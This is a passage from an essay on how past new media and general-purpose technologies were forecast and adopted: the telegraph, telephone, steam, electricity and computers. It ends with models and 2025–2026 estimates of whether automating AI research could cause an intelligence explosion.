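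That is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, though, because the cities without early presses got them later. Once the method of casting type was no longer secret, printers could set up almost anywhere. If printing then sped up growth in every city, the difference between early and late adopters would shrink while the total effect grew. A comparison between cities would miss this shared gain, which is the kind Kremer's model predicts.

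## What people expected of new media at the time

The first users of the telegraph expected it to do much more than narrow the gap between cotton prices. When the first Atlantic cable began to carry messages in August 1858, New York celebrated with fireworks that set the roof of City Hall on fire. Burns's *1858 Atlantic Cable New York Celebration* reprints reports of the official jubilee two weeks later, when about 15,000 people marched in a procession some four miles long. The Times of London wrote that nothing since Columbus compared with the cable, a remark quoted on the title page of Field's *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*.

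### The Atlantic cable and universal peace

The grandest hope for the telegraph was that it would end war. The Bristol Mirror predicted "bonds of peace between foreign nations", as quoted in The Orkney News' *Europe and America are united by Telegraph* (2026). President Buchanan's 1858 reply to Queen Victoria, printed in The Spectator, hoped for "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship". In a book published the same year, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick went further, writing that it was "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". Carey (1989), in *Communication as Culture*, quotes them as typical of the period.

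In *Signals from the Atlantic Cable*, Van Rensselaer (1858), a clergyman speaking at the cable celebration in Burlington, New Jersey, called the telegraph "the Oracle of Peace" because it might have prevented both the War of 1812 and the Battle of New Orleans. Britain had dropped the trade restrictions that helped to cause the war, but the news crossed the ocean too slowly to stop it. The armies later fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace.

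Van Rensselaer's argument applies only to wars that start or continue because of stale news, and few wars do. The telegraph had connected the American North and South for more than ten years when the Civil War began in 1861. In July 1914 the German emperor and the Russian tsar telegraphed each other directly, and their countries were at war within days. The first news sent over the Atlantic cable was of peace with China, a coincidence that delighted the New York papers, but the fighting resumed the next year. Britain and the United States have stayed at peace, as Van Rensselaer hoped, but they had already been at peace for forty-three years before the cable.

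He did better on trade. He expected the cable to make prices more equal on both sides of the Atlantic, which it did for cotton. He also expected it to curb rash speculation, but he was wrong. Carey explains that speculators used to buy wheat in cities where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive. Once everyone knew the prices everywhere, this became less profitable, and speculators turned to betting on how prices would change over time. They traded receipts for grain of a standard grade, often without seeing the grain.

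The telegraph sped up that change but did not start it. As Carey acknowledges, Chicago merchants were already selling grain for later delivery in the 1840s. Price changes in eastern markets took two years to reach Cincinnati in the 1820s but only four months by 1840, before there was a telegraph.

Van Rensselaer also missed the telegraph's effect on everyday timekeeping. He knew that astronomers could use the cable to measure longitude by comparing the local time in two places, but he did not suggest that people would give up local time. American towns set their clocks by the sun until November 18, 1883, when the railways, which used the telegraph to control their trains, introduced standard time zones.

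An 1858 newspaper article in the Walt Whitman Archive quotes the New York Tribune's estimate that the cable company could not earn less than 20% on its capital, but the cable broke down within weeks. Carey thinks the most accurate forecast of the period came from an anonymous supporter of a line to India, who expected it to make money and "strengthen British rule".

### The telephone and a forged dismissal

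Alexander Graham Bell's forecast for the telephone was sober and largely correct. In a letter to investors in March 1878, he described a central office that would connect houses, shops and factories, and further lines between cities. Other people expected the telephone to bring entertainment into the home. From 1893, subscribers in Budapest could listen to news and music by telephone, but radio later took over that business.

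American telephone companies were slow to see the appeal of ordinary conversation. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that they spent decades selling the telephone for business and household errands. Some discouraged customers from chatting, and the companies did not widely advertise friendly calls until the 1920s.

The best-known dismissal of the telephone is a fake. In a memo supposedly written in 1876, a committee at the telegraph company Western Union calls Bell's plan "idiotic on the face of it" and asks why anyone would use his device instead of sending a messenger to the telegraph office. Wondermark's *True Stuff* found no trace of this text in documents up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in an engineering journal in 1968, and the man who published it said he had combined two versions circulating among engineers around Boston. Playing in the World Game's *Bad Business Decisions*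 gives a shorter version, in which the telephone has "too many shortcomings", but labels it "purported".

William Orton, the president of Western Union, may have called the telephone a toy when Chauncey Depew, a railway lawyer, asked him whether to invest $10,000 in Bell's invention. The evidence is Depew's 1924 memoir, which appeared almost fifty years after the conversation. The remark is weak evidence of what Orton expected, because he had reasons to discourage Depew. He hated Bell's main backer, and Western Union soon acquired a rival inventor's patents and had Thomas Edison design a telephone for it.

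Some authentic dismissals of the telephone survive. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. An 1889 editorial, which Wondermark attributes to the journal Nature, called the telephone "only a convenience" and said many cities were giving it up.

### Radio, television and the early internet

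In 1930 the British politician Lord Birkenhead predicted that people would listen to debates on the radio and vote at once through devices in the telephone exchange. He thought this could revive the democracy of the ancient Greek cities. Radio brought politicians into people's homes, but listeners could not answer them. Carey argues that broadcasting lets more people listen while fewer can speak. By 1933 the German government was promoting a cheap radio so that every household could hear Hitler.

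Wang's *Technological predictions* quotes a narrower forecast, reported in 1938, that a machine in the home would receive a newspaper by radio every morning. Radio experts said only "certain technical details" stood in the way. The service never caught on, although people began reading newspapers on screens at home some sixty years later.

When the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff introduced regular television in the United States in April 1939, he said that it was bound to affect all of society and called it a torch of hope in a troubled world. Television did come to affect all of society, but the Second World War began that September. A month before Sarnoff's speech, The New York Times had doubted that television would ever compete with radio, reasoning that the average family did not have time to sit and watch a screen. By 1960 the average American household had its set on for about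 five hours a day.

The early internet attracted equally confident predictions in both directions. In 1996 the essayist John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace and could not enforce their rules there. China has since built a vast system of online censorship, and other governments routinely enforce their laws on the internet.

Sceptics did no better. In 1995, the engineer Robert Metcalfe predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. When it didn't, he blended his column and ate it in front of an audience. Quartz's review of forecasts from the 1990s includes the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who mocked the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. In the same 1995 Newsweek article, he insisted that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He was right, however, that people would struggle to tell good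 information from bad.

Hardly anyone in the 1990s foresaw that the billions of pages people were publishing on the web would become the text from which AI systems learned to write. This may be the web's most important effect on the prospect of a singularity.

### Why the same promise keeps returning

One forecast has come back with nearly every new medium. These versions all come from Carey's book:

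| Date | Author | Technology | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Michael Angelo Garvey | Telegraph | A network like a nervous system will harmonise mankind |
| 1860s | James Russell Lowell | Newspapers and telegraph | The whole nation becomes "a vast town-meeting" |
| 1930 | Lord Birkenhead | Radio and telephone | Greek democracy returns |
| 1934 | Lewis Mumford | Radio and telephone | A country can be almost as united as a small Greek city |
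| 1963 | Buckminster Fuller | Electric voting | Daily votes from home save democracy |

*The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution* (Carey and Quirk, 1970) tries to explain the repetition. The version that Carey later reprinted begins with Americans who hoped that steam power would make the country rich without creating Europe's slums. When the slums came anyway, reformers turned their hopes to electricity, which they expected to spread industry into small workshops and villages and so undo the damage steam had done. Supporters of the government's hydroelectric dams made similar promises in the 1930s, as did computer enthusiasts in the 1960s.

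Each technology was supposed to bring both wealth and power and a peaceful society of small, self-governing communities, though these were hard to achieve together. Carey and Quirk argue that technology usually delivered wealth and power. People could keep believing in the peaceful society by blaming the old machine and waiting for a new one. Companies had an interest in encouraging this. American electricity firms, for instance, presented themselves as the builders of a new civilisation while they gained control of the industry.

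Following the Canadian economist Harold Innis, Carey and Quirk argued that fast communication lets a government or company control a larger area from its centre. If they were right, the telegraph and radio had a great effect on politics, but the opposite of the one enthusiasts predicted.

Critics of these forecasts were sometimes too quick to call them failures. Mumford wrote in 1934 that electricity would bring back "the clear sky and clear water". Carey's book treats this as a broken promise, but the air in most rich cities is now far cleaner, partly because homes and factories there no longer burn coal. Mumford's forecast was decades early, as many forecasts of human-level AI have been.

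In *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), the historian Carolyn Marvin paid more attention to who was making the claims. She studied what electrical engineers and their journals wrote in the late nineteenth century. The engineers belonged to a young profession, wanted respect, and liked to present themselves as the people who understood the future. They told jokes about country people and others who misunderstood telephones, and they often imagined that electricity would make everyone else more like them. Marvin also found that many arguments about new media were really about who was allowed to talk to whom. For example, parents worried that the telephone would let unsuitable young men reach their daughters.

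The sociologist Vincent Mosco wrote *The Digital Sublime* (2004) after internet shares collapsed in 2000. He identified three myths about cyberspace: that it would end history, geography and politics. He thought simply debunking such myths was a mistake, because they show what people want and lead them to invest. He also argued that a technology has its greatest effect once it becomes ordinary and people stop making speeches about it.

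The Atlantic cable fits Mosco's pattern, since New York held its grandest celebration of the cable eight years before one worked reliably. The pattern is less useful for judging a new technology, because people also stop making speeches about technologies that fail.

### Shalizi's argument that the singularity is over

The Victorians were wrong about peace, but they may have been right that they were living through an unprecedented change. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that the change was the singularity itself. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, calls this a "semi-crank pet notion". He identifies the singularity with the Industrial Revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and says that it was over by the end of 1918. In his view, the period meets six criteria:

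1. Technology grew exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not foresee where it would lead.
2. Human life changed enormously, including people's surroundings, ways of thinking and social organisation.
3. The old limits of space and time disappeared.
4. People embraced a fusion of humanity and machines.
5. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling behaviour emerged, namely markets and bureaucracies.
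6. Those systems kept expanding and drew in more and more of the world.

The second and third are easy to accept. People at the time said the telegraph had brought about the "annihilation of time and space". The fifth is less strange than it sounds. Cotton merchants in New York and Liverpool used prices that no single person had set to move cotton to the mills that needed it. In that sense the market processed information, although people did all the thinking.

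The fourth is the weakest, since Shalizi gives no example, and a factory worker who had to keep pace with a machine could still leave it at the end of the day. The first fits the nineteenth century but is hard to reconcile with his end date of 1918, because productivity growth in the United States peaked in the 1950s.

Two economists have endorsed the idea. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, dates the singularity to 1776–1914, mainly because farming, spinning and other manual work occupied most people throughout history but now occupies a small and shrinking share. He adds that much of the world has yet to complete this change. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, believes innovation has been slower in the past half-century than in any other since the late eighteenth century. A reader replied that countries such as China were still industrialising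 very fast. If their industrialisation counts as part of the singularity, it has ended in some places and continues in others.

Shalizi has a good case if "singularity" means accelerating change or a prediction horizon, since nobody in 1776 could have described a city of 1914. The strongest reply is that people designed every improvement, even though steam engines drove the lathes that made parts for better steam engines. The pace still depended on the number of inventors, and it takes about twenty years to raise and educate another one, so industrialization was not an intelligence explosion.

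A defender of Shalizi could point out that the nineteenth century also changed how people invent. Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, for example, made invention a salaried job for a whole team. But this only brought more people into the work and helped them cooperate. Further improvements in how people invented still had to come from human minds, and none of Shalizi's six criteria covers whose minds do the inventing.

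His singularity was also slow. An essay in Commentary discusses why the Victorians did not suffer from "future shock", the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the distress caused by too much change. One likely reason is that the change took several generations. Most people never sent a message across the Atlantic, even after it suddenly became possible to do so in minutes.

### What exaggerated claims can and cannot show

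People said the telegraph would bring peace. It did not, but it still mattered a great deal. People also made extravagant claims for the radio newspaper, which hardly mattered at all. Sceptics often treat similar claims about AI as a reason to doubt it, and cite the telegraph as a precedent despite its importance.

If 90% of technologies that go on to transform society attract extravagant claims early on, and 90% of those that don't transform it do too, a forecaster can learn nothing from such claims about which technologies will. If the second figure were only 45%, the claims would double the odds that a technology would transform society. Nobody knows the real percentages, because historians have mostly collected claims about technologies that became famous.

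Lists of foolish dismissals have the same fault, since they leave out the sceptics who were right. Whether a sceptic looks foolish can also depend on the date of the list. People who had said that an Atlantic cable would never work looked wrong in August 1858, right a few weeks later and wrong again in 1866.

Studies that score many forecasts together are more informative than single forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts on a technology were no better at predicting its future than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

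Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that two futurists had expected in 1967 to arrive before 2000. Fewer than half did, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did. These figures cover only whether the inventions arrived. According to *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018), the historian Jill Lepore read a collection of forecasts from 1968 and concluded that most of the expected machines now exist, but most have had consequences "wildly different" from those people expected.

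One contributor to that collection, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that networks would carry pictures and text and let people operate computers from a distance, almost as universally as the telephone carried voices. But he said he could not guess how this would affect the world.

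## The delay between invention and economic growth

The steam engine and the electric motor eventually transformed industry, but for decades each added little to national growth. In the 1980s the computer seemed to be following the same pattern, and some economists now expect AI to do so too. To compare these cases, economists must estimate how much each technology contributed to a country's growth.

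### A worked example of growth accounting

Growth accounting divides the growth of output per worker into parts. Workers can produce more because each of them has more equipment, or because the same labour and equipment yield more than before. The second part is growth in total factor productivity. For a single technology, the calculation is

contribution = (income share × growth of equipment per worker) + yearly savings from cheaper equipment

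The income share is the part of national income that the technology's equipment earns for its owners. In a competitive market, equipment earns roughly what it adds to output. If the equipment earns 2% of national income, a 10% increase in the amount of equipment should therefore raise output by about 0.2%.

The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied this to the steam engines in British mines and factories between 1870 and 1910:

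- Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines earned 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.
- The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at constant prices. British industry had 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1907, so the saving came to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 points a year.

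Together these add up to 0.14 percentage points a year. British output per worker was growing by roughly 1% a year, so the engines account for about a seventh of the growth.

This figure overstates steam's net contribution to growth, because without steam, investors would have put some of the money into water wheels or something else useful. But it leaves out spillovers, the gains a technology brings to other parts of production, such as a better way to lay out a factory. Spillovers matter a great deal for electricity.

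### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in Britain steam did not supply as much power as water until about 1830. This table shows how many percentage points steam added to the yearly growth of British output per worker. The figures include steamships, which Crafts left out in 2003.

| Period | Engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
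| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam power's largest contribution to economic growth was less than half a percentage point, and it came about eighty years after Watt's patent, when most people would say the Industrial Revolution was over.

Early steam engines were too expensive to run. Before Watt, an engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. High pressure required stronger boilers, and textile mills had no economical boiler of this kind until the 1840s. On steamships, coal also took up space needed for cargo.

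Spillovers probably added little to the early steam engine's effect on economic growth. The famous textile machines of the eighteenth century were all designed for other sources of power, and canals had made large industrial cities possible before the railways came. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, cites an estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his engine. Spillovers may have been larger after 1850, which would make the delay look even longer.

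### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor along the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

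Manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883, but at first they only replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. A single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Electricity let a mill draw power from a distant waterfall, but it didn't change how people worked inside the mill.

Later, factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved steadily through the plant, and could alter one department without stopping the others.

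Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. The share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which points to a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

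By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, as factories bought more equipment. It then rose by 52% between 1919 and 1929, while output per hour of work rose by 72%.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. A mill with working shafts and belts still made money, and unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, paid off best in a new building. Electricity from power stations stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional networks brought the price down.

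David and Wright argue that electricity's effect on economic growth also depended on changes in the labour market. Before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year arrived from Europe. The First World War and then new laws stopped most of them, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost at least 50% more, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong incentive to reorganise work and keep experienced staff.

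By one estimate that Crafts uses, unit drive accounted for 2.4 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in manufacturing in the 1920s, or nearly half. The estimate comes from comparing industries that adopted unit drive at different speeds. The true figure could be lower, because industries that were already building new plants to meet booming demand would have had both more motors and faster growth.

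### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *Computer and Dynamo*, David advised economists puzzled by this to look at the history of electrification, and he made the same case in a shorter article in 1990. The two technologies were at similar stages. Computers provided about 5% of the services of American business equipment in 1985 and 14% in 1990, while electric motors had gone from 5% to 11% of factory power between 1899 and 1904. By that comparison, expecting productivity gains from computers in 1987 was like expecting them from electric motors in about 1902.

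Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. These are the yearly growth rates for American businesses outside farming, from estimates by the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts reproduces:

| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36% | 1.54% | 2.43% |
| Points from computers, software and telecoms | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
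| Points from everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

All of the acceleration came from information technology. The table also suggests that Solow's remark was wrong even when he made it, since computers and related equipment were already providing half of the growth. The shortfall was in growth from other sources. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

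Information technology contributed more to growth in 1974–1990 than steam did in its best period, although part of the difference comes from better statistics. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts's rough figures suggest that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to information technology's contribution. Without it, the contribution would have been about 0.5 points, not far above steam's 0.41.

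The boom ended around 2004. Growth in American output per hour roughly halved, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022) reports slowdowns in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, for example, growth fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021. Smartphones, social media and cloud computing all spread during the slowdown.

### Gordon's case against the computer

The economist Robert Gordon thinks most of the economic benefit of computers came in the boom of 1995 to 2004. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern sanitation changed nearly every part of life, while computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information. Total factor productivity in the United States grew about three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as it did afterwards.

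Many of the older gains could also happen only once. When families get running water, they stop carrying water from a well, and no later improvement in plumbing can save them that work again. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet airliner in about a century, but most airliners today are no faster than those of 1958. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) summarises the argument that such inventions were low-hanging fruit and few are left.

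Gordon has also asked audiences to choose between keeping running water and indoor toilets and keeping everything invented since 2002. Almost everyone chooses the water and toilets. The question works well in a talk, but it is a poor test because it compares ten years of inventions with centuries of plumbing.

The timing of the gains is better evidence. The factory boom of the 1920s began about fifty years of fast growth, while the computer boom lasted roughly ten years, from 1995 to 2004. That boom may have been only a first wave, with the larger reorganisation of offices still to come. Growth accounting can't settle this, because it measures only the gains that have already arrived.

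### Free goods and the J-curve

Perhaps the gains did arrive but weren't counted in the statistics. National output includes the sale of an encyclopedia to a family, but not the family's free use of Wikipedia. It also leaves out free maps, search engines and video calls, apart from what their owners earn from advertising.

People clearly value free services, but these would have to provide unmeasured benefits worth nearly a fifth of everything Australia produces to account for the country's productivity slowdown. If Australian output per hour had kept growing by 2.2% a year after 2004, it would have been about 18% higher by 2021 than it was.

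The statistics also missed benefits in the past. Clean water saved the lives of many children, but national output doesn't include the value of those lives. Unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they have grown faster than they used to, and Gordon thinks the earlier inventions had larger unmeasured benefits.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an explanation based on investment rather than free services. To benefit from a new technology, companies have to retrain staff, redesign their procedures and write software. Much of this work has lasting value, but the national accounts don't record it as investment.

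Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each produce one unit a year. It buys a new computer system, and ten of the workers spend a year redesigning how the company operates. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company has gained a valuable new design. Later the same 100 workers produce 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, although part of the increase is a return on the earlier design work. A graph of measured productivity would dip and then climb, roughly like a letter J.

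Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The version they published in 2021 gives the same figure for 2017. The correction therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004, much less than the slowdown. Most of the gap already existed by the end of 2004, so the correction must also raise growth before then, and the slowdown may be no smaller as a result. The J-curve is a good reason to distrust early productivity figures for a new technology, but it does not show that the slowdown was not real.

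### Whether the delay is getting shorter

In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) found that steam, electricity and computers all had large effects on productivity, but that only steam and electricity did so after a substantial delay. The trend toward shorter delays depends on the starting date chosen for each technology.

| Technology | Starting point | Largest measured contribution | Delay |
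|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 0.41 points a year, from about 1850 | About 80 years |
| Electricity | First commercial power stations, about 1881 | About 1 point a year, from about 1919 | About 40 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1.8 points a year, from about 1996 | About 25 years |
| Computers, with an earlier start | First commercial computers, about 1951 | The same | About 45 years |

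These three cases are weak evidence that the delay is shrinking, because their starting points are adjustable. The delay shrinks with each technology if computers are dated from the microprocessor, but if they are dated from the room-sized machines of the 1950s, their delay is slightly longer than electricity's. Dating steam from Watt's patent also makes its delay look shorter, since mines had been using an earlier kind of steam engine for more than fifty years. The sizes of the growth effects aren't strictly comparable either, because only the figure for electricity includes spillovers.

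Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies.

| Technology | Date of invention used | Average delay before a country adopted it |
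|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Adoption has almost certainly become faster, but the table exaggerates the change. The data end in 2023, so the longest delay they can show for a technology invented in 2009 is fourteen years. A 4G network is also an upgrade for phone companies that already have masts and customers, while the first telephone companies had to string wires to every house. Solar power is the exception among the newer technologies because, much like steam, it was far too expensive for decades after its invention.

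Countries that start late are also catching up faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as rich countries do.

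Generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures, is not among the 31 technologies, but it has probably spread faster than most of them. Many people already had a phone or computer that could run it, so they could try it without buying anything.

Fast adoption doesn't guarantee fast gains. A mill owner in 1895 who ran the old shafts with a new electric motor would have counted as an adopter of electricity in a survey, but had gained little from it. Some older plants still worked that way in the 1960s. In the 1980s, many companies similarly used personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframes.

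The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's 2021 study, gives three reasons for the delays: technologies improve gradually, equipment takes time to get cheaper, and companies take time to reorganise. Rapid technical progress can speed up the first two processes, but it has much less effect on the third if managers and workers still have to redesign the work themselves, replace old systems and learn new jobs.

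Under that condition, the largest gains from AI would probably come well after most people have started using it. If AI follows the computer's timetable, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, those gains would arrive in the late 2040s. Kishtainy expects AI to bring economic gains sooner than steam or electricity did, because computers did so, though the comparison is rough because it depends on the starting dates. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also finds that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually, but expects unusually profound change if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields. The timetable would then no longer depend on how quickly people can reorganise their work.

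## Arguments over whether AI will repeat the pattern

Steam, electricity and computers spread as fast as people reorganised their work around them, and people designed every improvement to them. Those who expect AI to follow the same pattern think it will raise productivity over decades and then become ordinary. People who expect an intelligence explosion don't group AI with these earlier technologies, because it might invent every later one.

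In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) lists seven past upheavals, including writing, the Columbian Exchange, the printing press, nuclear weapons and the internet. He concludes that history offers "no examples of true singularities", because societies eventually absorbed each one into new institutions. "Absorbed" is a generous description of some of them, such as the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, in which the diseases killed most of the people in the Americas. Makrehchi would still see a break with the past if AI systems materially improved their own training without human oversight.

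### Research that feeds on itself

The case for a break depends on a simple model. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

dA/dt = R × A^φ

As in Sandberg's formula, φ measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more, and it is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, R grows along with A. For example, a new algorithm that needs half as much computing power lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

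dA/dt = A^p

where p is 1 + φ. This is how A grows from a starting value of 1:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

If p is 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which grows without bound as t approaches 2. If p is 0.5, it is A = (1 + t/2)², which is only 4 at t = 2. Machines do all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough for an explosion. Good's argument skipped this step. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified it as the key issue and called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

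Whenever A doubles, the number of artificial researchers doubles too. Research can therefore keep getting harder and still explode, as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many researchers as the last to take the same time. The threshold is p = 1, where it needs exactly twice as many. If p is 1.5, the next doubling needs only about 1.4 times as many, so it takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If p is 0.5, it needs about 2.8 times as many, so it takes about 1.4 times as long.

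Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used nearly the same equation to illustrate the timing. He assumed that computers double in performance every eighteen months, that the human brain was 100 times as powerful as the best of them, and that machines take over the engineering once they match it, which happens after ten years. Performance then becomes infinite 2.2 years after the takeover, around 2032, if the exponent is 2, but nearly 22 years after it if the exponent is 1.1, which leaves plenty of time for factors outside the equation to intervene.

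Kendiukhov also points out that steady exponential growth before the takeover is compatible with any value of the exponent p, because people are still doing the engineering, so past trends in computing alone can't reveal p. If machines take over gradually, though, growth should start to speed up before they match people at everything.

### Estimates of the exponent

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence on φ. It found that ideas were getting harder to find in nearly every field it covered. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

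These results, which sceptics often cite together, have opposite implications for an explosion. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip designers, progress in chips would have exploded. For the whole economy, Bloom and his colleagues' estimate implies that each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as many researchers as the last, and no plausible feedback would supply that many.

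AI software could resemble either case. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) focused on software because better programs can run on existing chips, while new chips need factories. They asked how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If the answer is more than one, AI that improves its own software can make progress faster and faster. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in a follow-up later that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The table converts these figures to the same terms as Bloom's, assuming that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

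| | Researchers needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 8.6 times | −1.1 |
| AI software, low estimate | 5.7 times | −0.5 |
| Threshold for an explosion | 2 times | 1 |
| AI software, middle estimate | 1.8 times | 1.2 |
| AI software, high estimate | 1.2 times | 1.7 |
| Computer chips | 1.15 times | 1.8 |

The middle estimate is just past the threshold, so a modest obstacle could reverse the result. Davidson and Houlden expected the gains to run out as software approached its limits. They thought an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress, but probably not more than ten, into less than one year.

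Estimates from 2026 are no closer together. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that the loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would lead to further improvements only a tenth to a fifth as large, so an initial gain of 10% would grow to between 11% and 12.5% and stop. Naam added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next. He also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but this was disputed within weeks, when the evaluation group METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic.

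The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also expect diminishing returns. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but as the chip figures show, rising resource needs don't rule it out unless they outpace the growth in researchers.

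On the other side, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed", but concludes that using AI to improve AI could overcome diminishing returns and radically speed up progress. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio put their names to this warning, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic.

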